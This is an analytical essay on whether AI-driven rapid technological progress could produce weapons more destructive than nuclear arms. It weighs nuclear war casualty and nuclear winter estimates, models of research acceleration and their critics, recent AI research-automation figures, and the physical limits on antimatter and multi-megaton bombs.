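# Could the singularity produce weapons more destructive than nuclear arms, and how should that shape preparation?

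## What would count as more destructive than nuclear arms?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or follow. AI systems might then do most scientific research, and decades of technical progress, possibly including new weapons, could arrive within a few years. Nuclear arms are the obvious comparison for such weapons. They are weapons of mass destruction, a class that also includes biological and chemical weapons and anything else able to kill very large numbers of people. Whether a future weapon would be "more destructive" than a nuclear one depends on what one measures and on how bad a nuclear war would be. Scientists' estimates of the harm from a nuclear war still differ by a factor of ten or more.

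The core of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The usual term for such a machine is now superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

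The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the name for what would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world because something smarter than they are is driving events. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, apparently about ordinary technical progress, but for Vinge its essence was superhuman intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

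In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) divide the singularity into three processes that could feed one another. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. A technology explosion is a large, sustained speed-up of technical progress in general, which happens when AI supplies the research labour. They think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human workers. A technology explosion could produce new kinds of weapon, while an industrial explosion could produce enormous numbers of existing kinds without any new physics.

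### The nuclear baseline

The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured by the weight of TNT that would release as much. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million. Nobody knows exactly how many people the bomb killed. In *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) traced two sets of estimates, one near 70,000 and the other near 140,000.

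In 1961, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. After that, the growth was in the number of warheads, which peaked worldwide at roughly 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' tally in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the destructive power of all the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold from 1925 to that Cold War peak.

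The stock is much smaller now. Kristensen and Korda (2026) count about 12,187 warheads in nine countries as of January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert. Russia and the United States own nearly 86 per cent of the total. The total is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 over the year.

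Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result* estimates that a US–Russian nuclear exchange would directly kill around 88 million people in expectation, under the more pessimistic of its assumptions about how much the two sides would target cities. Much of this figure depends on targeting. Missile silos are mostly in thinly populated areas, so a war limited to silos and bases would immediately kill far fewer people than one that spread to cities.

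The blast, heat and fallout of a nuclear war could hardly kill everyone. Ladish points out in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* that wind spreads fallout very unevenly, so some places would almost certainly escape even if the attackers tried to irradiate everyone. His map of a one-megaton burst at ground level shows about 1,140 square kilometres where the dose rate reaches 1,000 rads an hour (a few hundred rads in a short time can kill). Even on the very generous assumptions that every usable warhead in the world yielded a megaton and that none of these zones overlapped, they would cover about 11 million square kilometres, or some 7 per cent of the Earth's land. People outside those zones would still face lower but dangerous doses. The argument that a nuclear war could kill billions depends instead on its effects on the weather.

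### How bad would a nuclear winter be?

Nuclear winter starts when warheads set cities alight and the fires send up soot. Sunlight warms the soot, and the warmed air lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it can dim the sun for years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, harvests fail, and people far from any explosion starve. Climate scientists first raised this possibility in the 1980s, and a group around Alan Robock at Rutgers University has since revived it with modern climate models. Rutgers University's *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth* summarises one such study, which projected that an all-out US–Russian war would bring below-freezing summer temperatures to much of the Northern Hemisphere and shorten growing seasons by almost 90 per cent in some areas.

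Xia, Robock, Scherrer and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known death estimates in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, published in *Nature Food*. They simulated six wars, each producing a different amount of soot, and modeled how the resulting weather would affect the main staple crops and the world's fisheries. They then estimated how many people the remaining food could keep alive two years after the war, assuming that international trade in food had stopped and that people ate half of the grain that normally goes to livestock. Four of the six wars show the pattern.

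| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

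The smaller wars represent a conflict between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents one between Russia and the United States with its allies. In every row, hunger threatens many times more people than the explosions kill.

Critics have disputed the early steps in this sequence. In 2018, a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that most of the soot stayed below the stratosphere, which would mean little lasting cooling. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had modeled an American suburb, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The two groups have not resolved the disagreement.

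The largest scenario, which puts 4,400 warheads on cities, is also open to doubt. Russia and the United States have about 3,570 deployed warheads between them, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and they would aim many of those at silos and bases. The scenario is still possible, because warheads in storage could make up the number and many real ones yield more than 100 kilotons, but it is near the top of what today's arsenals could do. The assumption about trade also raises the estimated death toll, since countries with food to spare might sell some of it. On the other hand, the model does not count deaths from fallout or from the collapse of hospitals and power grids.

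In 2021, the US Congress asked for an outside review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, covering everything from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) left out fallout and found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage of the causal chain. It recommended that US agencies fund systematic comparisons of rival models. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This gives some support to critics of the Rutgers work, but uncertainty at every stage does not show that the famine figures are too high.

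MacAskill and Moorhouse are more definite, writing that a catastrophic nuclear winter seems unlikely even after a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals, though much more likely if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude. Their footnote cites a single report, *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?* (Rodriguez, 2019). Rodriguez originally estimated 20 million tonnes of smoke and a chance of just under 1 per cent of a "severe" winter, which she took to begin at 50 million tonnes. After outside criticism, she raised the central estimate to 30 million tonnes, with a range of 14 to 66 million, and the chance of a severe winter to about 11 per cent.

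Eleven per cent is still "unlikely", but that judgement depends heavily on where "severe" starts. Rodriguez's central estimate of 30 million tonnes of smoke is slightly more than in the second row of the table, where 1.4 billion people have no food. If the smoke estimate and the crop model are both about right, the *expected* result of a US–Russian war is a famine far deadlier than the war itself, even without a "severe" winter. Rodriguez also says that her estimates assume the nuclear winter research is correct, and that anyone who discounts it should substantially reduce the expected harm. Her report therefore supports a low probability for the very worst climates, but gives much weaker support to the idea that today's arsenals could not starve a billion people.

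To outdo a large nuclear war, a new weapon would have to kill roughly a hundred million people if the critics are right about soot, or several billion if Xia and her colleagues are right. A claim that a future weapon would be "worse than nuclear war" means little unless its author specifies a death toll in that range.

### Five senses of "more destructive"

People who call one weapon more destructive than another may mean that it releases more energy, that one attack with it could kill more people, that it kills more people per dollar, that more states or groups could attack with it, or that someone is more likely to use it. A weapon can easily exceed another on one of these measures but not on the rest, and much confusion about future weapons comes from switching between them.

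A weapon's yield measures the energy it releases, which is a poor guide to the harm it does. The most powerful weapon ever detonated, a Soviet bomb tested over an Arctic island in 1961, caused no recorded deaths. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures. Even among bombs, harm doesn't rise in proportion to yield, because the area that blast destroys grows more slowly than yield does. AI could therefore make the world much more dangerous without increasing the size of the largest explosion.

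Deaths per attack counts everyone who dies because of one decision to attack, whether the attacker uses one bomb or a thousand. For nuclear arms, this ranges from around a hundred thousand at Hiroshima to millions or billions in an all-out war. If nuclear war would leave survivors, a weapon that left none would be worse. People who care about future generations would consider it far worse than the additional deaths alone would make it, because it would also prevent those generations from existing.

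The atomic bomb shows that one weapon can be more destructive than another by one measure and less destructive by a different one. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. That falls between the two estimates for Hiroshima five months later and is more than either of Wellerstein's estimates for Nagasaki, which are about 40,000 and 70,000. The Tokyo raid therefore ranks above Nagasaki in deaths per attack but far below it in energy per weapon, since each incendiary released a minute fraction of an atomic bomb's energy. The atomic bomb allowed a single aircraft to cause destruction that had previously required a fleet.

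Deaths per dollar is hard to define because a weapon has two costs, one for inventing it and one for making another. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion at the time. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so each death cost very roughly $10,000 to $18,000 in the money of the day. This leaves out the B-29 bomber that carried them, which cost more to develop and build than the bombs did. But nearly all of the $2 billion went on research and on factories that could go on making bombs, so the next bomb would have cost a small fraction as much. The two explosions would affect these costs separately, with cheap research labour lowering the cost of invention and automated factories lowering the cost of each further copy.

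Nuclear arms look least frightening when judged by how many actors could attack with them. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have them, and the smallest arsenal, North Korea's, has perhaps 60 assembled warheads. One reason is that the bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large and expensive plants to produce. Another is the kind of technology involved. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025) contrasts nuclear and space technology, which governments paid for and controlled and whose civilian and military versions tend to look different, with technologies such as AI and robotics. Private money funds much of the newer work, and harmless and dangerous systems may look identical. A weapon with a tenth of the killing power of a hydrogen bomb could be more dangerous overall if a few thousand groups could build it.

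A weapon's likelihood of use is also separate from its destructive power. States have used nuclear weapons in war on two days, both in August 1945, although MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply more than one close call a decade on average. Fear of retaliation partly explains this, but it would not restrain someone who could use a weapon secretly or with impunity. New technology could also make existing nuclear weapons more likely to be used, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat separately from growth in destructive power. For example, a country that expects its rival to gain an effective missile defence might strike before the defence is ready, and the war could involve only types of warhead that exist today.

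The last two senses combine with deaths per attack to give expected deaths per year, which are roughly the number of actors able to attack, times the chance that a given one of them does so in a year, times the number of people an attack kills. A weapon that kills a hundredth as many people as a nuclear war causes the same expected deaths if attacks with it are a hundred times as frequent. By this measure, a hundred disasters that kill a million people each are as bad as one that kills a hundred million. There are decent reasons to reject that, because societies can recover from one smaller disaster and prepare for the next, but may not be able to after a single very large one.

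## How fast could AI bring new weapons?

Defences against a new weapon, and agreements about it, tend to come after the weapon itself. That delay would matter much more if AI sped up research but not politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the best-developed argument for such a speed-up. It starts from the growth of AI research effort, argues that AI effort will probably catch up with human effort, and then estimates how much faster technology would advance. The arithmetic is fairly robust, but the argument also relies on the much less robust assumption that thinking is what limits research. That assumption matters more for some weapons than for others.

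### From research effort to a century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. To compare AI research effort with this, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. The computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year because of better algorithms and larger training runs. The computing power available to run these systems grows about two and a half times a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year.

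AI's research effort could grow quickly and still be tiny, so the argument also depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems collectively do as much research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and could happen well within one. Their evidence, from early 2025, includes a test of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did only slightly better than guessing. Eighteen months later, the best models outscored experts. They acknowledge that such tests are self-contained and quick to mark, while real researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for a result.

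Once AI research capacity starts catching up with human capacity, it could do so quickly. Suppose AI supplied the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, against about ten million human ones. It would match the human total in 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, or in about three years if it grew fivefold a year.

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an "idea production function" from the economics of growth:

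Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its proportional growth rate, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is less than one. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make research only about 30 times faster. Ideas also get harder to find because people find the easy ones first, and β, set at 2.4, measures how quickly this happens. With these values, each time the technology level doubles, the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The estimates come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress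 stayed roughly constant.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at a rate of λg/β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, 4 per cent annual growth in researchers leads to 1.25 per cent annual growth in technology. To make a century of progress at that rate in a decade, technology would have to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5 per cent a year.

The paper's notes calculate how many researchers this would take. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, making research ten times faster immediately would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many of them. Ideas also get harder to find, so maintaining that speed requires the number of researchers to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years (1.4^10). Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620, which is the paper's "factor of 600". This is slightly low,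 because a full century of 4 per cent growth multiplies the number of researchers by about 50, not 29, which would make the total about 1,100. Later in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1,000, which is roughly what ten annual doublings produce.

They then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. The aggressive one includes a software feedback loop, in which AI researchers make AI more efficient and so create more AI researchers.

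| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

One sentence in the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion, but the yearly rates only support ten million. Even the conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in a decade, according to the model. The surplus is so large that moderate changes to λ or β would not remove it. To reject this conclusion, one would have to deny that AI will reach parity, or that more thinking would produce results at anything like this rate.

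### The atomic bomb in 200 days

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later, in early 1927. (The real gap, from December 1938 to July 1945, would shrink to nearer 240 days.) The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

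Technology would speed up, but people would still think, argue and learn at their old speed. If everything sped up equally, history would reach the same place sooner. To show the effect of this mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The thought experiment illustrates well how little time governments might have. It is a much weaker forecast of how soon a particular weapon would arrive, because it speeds up construction sites and factories along with laboratories. A "century in a decade" is also an average across all of technology, so it need not include a century's worth of new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it could happen with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields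 advanced enough.

### Experiments, materials, factories and testing

Research needs laboratories, equipment and physical labour as well as thinking. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S in their formula with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P never grew, C would have to start 3.7 times higher than before and then grow 43 per cent faster. Together, these changes would raise C about 7,000-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold rise, which is only a thousandth of the rise in the conservative scenario.

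The exponents matter less here than the shape of the formula. The formula lets thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories, so ten times as much thinking always more than triples the rate of progress. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the "elasticity of substitution", which is exactly one in this formula. If it were a half, and everything else stayed the same, even infinite thinking with today's laboratories would make research only about 2.5 times faster. Nobody can yet measure the true value for AI systems that do research on their own, and whether they could fit a century of progress into a decade could depend on it.

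In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones no matter how many people are available. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in researchers would make progress about 13 times faster. But that calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they write that once they include it, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear. This is a serious concession, and the main text is considerably more confident.

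They reply that AI systems could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest with extraordinary care. If equipment were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to getting the most from each experiment. Companies could also move people into laboratory work and later replace them with robots. All of this would reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but it would help less when each experiment takes months and depends on the one before.

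These obstacles would hold up some weapons much more than others:

- **Software.** A cyberattack tool needs no new materials, and AI systems can write, try out and copy it inside computers. It would face the shortest delay.
- **Drones and other improved versions of existing weapons.** Better guidance or coordination is largely a software problem. Making a great many more of them would still take factories.
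- **Engineered organisms.** The delay here is hard to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse list synthetic biology among the fields where simulation could often replace experiments, but they list drug development among the slow ones. Both depend on how molecules behave inside living things, which people cannot yet predict reliably.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Materials are the main obstacle. A better design does not produce any plutonium or enriched uranium.
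- **Weapons based on machines or physics that nobody has demonstrated.** These would probably take longest, since they would need a long series of experiments, then new tools, and then factories to make them.

The time it takes to build factories would limit how quickly an attacker could get anything needed in large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took ten months. In one of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, and the number of factories doubles every two and a half years. Robots might eventually build factories much faster, but people would have to build the first robots capable of this.

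A government that wants a weapon for deterrence needs to know that it works and will probably want to test it, which takes time and may alert its rivals. An attacker who is indifferent to failure can skip some of that testing, but a government that wants to vaccinate its population can't. Even after Pfizer announced the trial results for its COVID-19 vaccine, almost a month passed before the US drug regulator's key advisory meeting, possibly in part because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Faster research could therefore help attackers before it helps defenders, even if AI sped up both sides' research equally.

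### Could progress accelerate without limit?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was far more intelligent than people. That is a stronger claim than a century of progress in a decade, and he thinks a claim so extraordinary needs correspondingly good evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress is also held back by whichever essential step is hardest to improve, and hardware faces physical limits. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements, as in chess and weather forecasting.

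MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation already accounts for the first objection. They also cite estimates that doubling the research effort on software generally more than doubles its performance or efficiency, and from these they put the chance of an accelerating software feedback loop at about 50%. Their conservative scenario doesn't include the loop, so new weapons could still arrive very quickly even if Thorstad is right about runaway growth.

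The point about linear improvements is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much more useful the stronger system would be for inventing things. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, since it applies to a century of progress in a decade as well as to the singularity.

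Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also asks what growth towards a true mathematical singularity would require. Economists often model self-improving AI with the equation Ȧ = kA^r, where A is now the AI's capability. Capability grows exponentially if r is one and reaches infinity on a definite date if r is greater than one. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain instantly helped to produce the next. But AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build a better one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time".

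Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds come before it. The lengths of those rounds must add up to a finite total, while their gains add up to infinity. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient. Rounds lasting two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit into four years. But if each round took at least a month, at most 48 would fit. Capability could still grow faster than any exponential, but it could not reach infinity, no matter how much each round added.

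Each generation of AI improvement seems very likely to take some minimum time. According to Ord, some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, but those loops alone would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI took over the work, then settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

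Ord stresses that this does not make self-improving AI safe. Even without a singularity, if progress kept its ordinary shape but ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's advances, and a decade would bring a century's. Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether an explosion is under way, because later gains could speed up or fade. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the self-improvement loop was getting shorter.

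### Would new technology spread that quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect their effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which is especially slow where mistakes can kill. They point out that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took decades.

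Narayanan and Kapoor explain persuasively why AI might transform the economy slowly, but their argument is less persuasive about weapons. A new medicine has to reach millions of patients before it changes a country's death rate, whereas in 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with two bombs and a few aircrews. Armies take time to train people and rewrite their plans, so the argument does apply to a weapon that needs a whole army to operate it, but it is much weaker for one that a small team could use. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and has dynamics of its own.

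### How much AI research does AI do now?

A speed-up would probably show first in AI research, since AI companies have the best models, the most computing power and every incentive to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing a measure of this called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from zero, for work without AI, to five, for work that AI does entirely by itself. At level three, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level four, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

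Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level three or above, and none was at level five. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

That is a remarkable change in six months, but the figures come from the company's own reading of its internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. To make it ten times faster, nine-tenths of the work would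 have to take no time.

Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the people who check the code became the bottleneck. The company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI do the checking, but it would then know less about what it is building. A weapons laboratory under pressure from a rival would also be tempted to let AI check its work.

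Other evidence suggests that the share of work AI can do will keep rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy or chips could stall progress, but considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off.

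Mathematics shows most clearly what AI can do without physical constraints. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof has about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step, and specialists certified it the next day. No human yet fully understands it, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

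Two days after the proof appeared, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, warned that "superintelligence is arriving". He wrote that future models would speed up research in fields including biology, economics and weapons, possibly beyond what people could understand or monitor. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as writing that many physicists would call the bomb's discovery "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. He also argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the proof, so AI should soon be able to automate that research. But the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, flatly denies that superintelligence is coming.

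Wang may well be right about the relative difficulty of the ideas, but we can infer little from that about how long a weapon takes to build. The proof needed no materials, and a computer could check whether each of Claude's steps was valid. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has depended on problems whose answers a computer can mark automatically, and that performance may level off where answers can't be marked this way. A new weapon has to work in the physical world, where checking an idea can mean building it. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on uranium and plutonium plants, which required more than solving problems on paper. Wang himself says AI still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Supplying these may take weeks for a cyberweapon,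 but it could be most of the work for a weapon that needs new materials and new factories.

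## Could AI lead to bigger bombs, or only more of them?

The atomic bomb released millions of times more energy per kilogram than any explosive before it. Known physics doesn't allow another increase that large. States could already build far larger bombs than the ones they have, but decades ago they chose to have many smaller ones instead. AI is therefore more likely to change the number of nuclear weapons than the size of the biggest, though the number also depends heavily on politics.

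### How much energy can a kilogram release?

Fission, which powered the Hiroshima bomb, splits heavy atomic nuclei such as uranium. Fusion joins light nuclei, most easily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Annihilation happens when ordinary matter meets antimatter, whose particles have the same mass as ordinary ones but the opposite charge. All of the mass of both becomes energy. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy released in each case, which depends only on how much of the mass is converted.

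| Source of energy | Energy per kilogram | Share of mass converted |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 1 kilogram of TNT, by definition | About 5 billionths of 1 per cent |
| Complete fission | About 17 kilotons | About 0.08 per cent |
| Complete deuterium-tritium fusion | About 80 kilotons | About 0.4 per cent |
| Matter-antimatter annihilation | About 21 megatons | 100 per cent |

Going from TNT to fission multiplied the energy per kilogram by about 17 million, but going from fusion to matter-antimatter annihilation would multiply it by only about 270 and leave no mass to convert. CERN's *Antimatter* puts the second ratio at about 50, which does not fit the standard values. The annihilation figure counts the ordinary matter as well as the antimatter. Physics Today's *are antimatter bombs for real* gives 19 megatons for a pound of antimatter, which agrees with the table after adding the pound of ordinary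 matter it destroys.

Real bombs are heavier than their fuel and never burn all of it. The largest one, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, weighed about 27 tonnes. Its designers planned a yield of 100 megatons but halved it for the test (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). At full strength it would have released about 3.7 kilotons per kilogram, so even a perfect fusion bomb could release only about twenty times as much per kilogram. These limits apply to weapons that do harm by releasing energy they carry, not to a germ that multiplies inside its victims.

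Antimatter would be an extremely powerful explosive if anyone could get enough of it. Uranium and hydrogen already contain their energy when people extract them, but antimatter occurs naturally only as stray particles, so people have to make it and supply all of its energy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, delivers about 400 million antiprotons an hour to its experiments. A year of non-stop production at that rate would yield about 500 joules, enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds.

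CERN estimated, in answers to questions about the antimatter-bomb thriller *Angels & Demons*, that making antimatter takes about a billion times more energy than the antimatter contains, and that one gram would cost more than €1,000 trillion. Wolchover's *Will Antimatter Destroy the World?* quotes a similar estimate from the CERN physicist Rolf Landua, who says a gram would cost $1,000 trillion and take 100 million years to produce. About a third of a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, and at Landua's price it would cost roughly three times the world's annual economic output.

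Storage is nearly as difficult. Antiprotons repel one another, and CERN's biggest traps hold only about a billion of them. Holding that third of a gram would take hundreds of trillions of such traps. When CERN loaded antiprotons onto a lorry in November 2025, the equipment weighed almost a tonne and was built for 100 to 1,000 particles.

Most of these obstacles are engineering problems rather than laws of nature. If production were perfectly efficient, a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for a one-megaton explosion in about seven weeks. Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that antimatter could replace conventional weapons if a cheap, plentiful supply appeared "in the distant future". Superhuman engineers might create such a supply sooner, but they would have to improve efficiency a billionfold and invent a new kind of storage. States would also seem to have little reason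 to build an antimatter bomb, since, as Landua points out, the great powers already have hydrogen bombs a thousand times more powerful than his hypothetical gram of antimatter. An antimatter bomb would also explode whenever its trap failed, so storing it for years would be dangerous.

### The 10,000-megaton bomb

Hydrogen bombs, also called thermonuclear weapons, get much of their energy from fusion, and physicists know of no upper limit on their yield. In 1949, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi advised the US government against building one, warning that there was "no inherent limit in the destructive power" it might reach.

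Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, spent years exploring how powerful bombs could become. Wellerstein's *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012) repeats a story from one of Teller's colleagues that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on his blackboard during the Second World War, each with its method of delivery. The method for the largest was "Backyard", because it would probably have killed everyone on Earth wherever it was set off.

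In July 1954, four months after the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, Teller told a government advisory committee that his laboratory was working on two much larger ones. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and Sundial 10,000, nearly 670,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. One committee member was shocked and said a bomb that large would contaminate the Earth. Rabi, who chaired the committee, thought the talk was an advertising stunt. But the laboratory worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place. A 1963 study suggested that a 10,000-megaton explosion 45 kilometres up could start fires across an area 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

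Nobody built Sundial, and most of Teller's testimony about it is still secret, so we can't be sure it would have worked. The US Air Force studied bombs of up to 1,000 megatons in 1958 and concluded that one might be feasible but not desirable. Its radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's territory, and even testing it might be impractical. Weapons scientists were seriously considering such bombs with the knowledge and computers of the 1950s, so a government that wanted one today would hardly need superintelligence.

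### Why states chose smaller warheads

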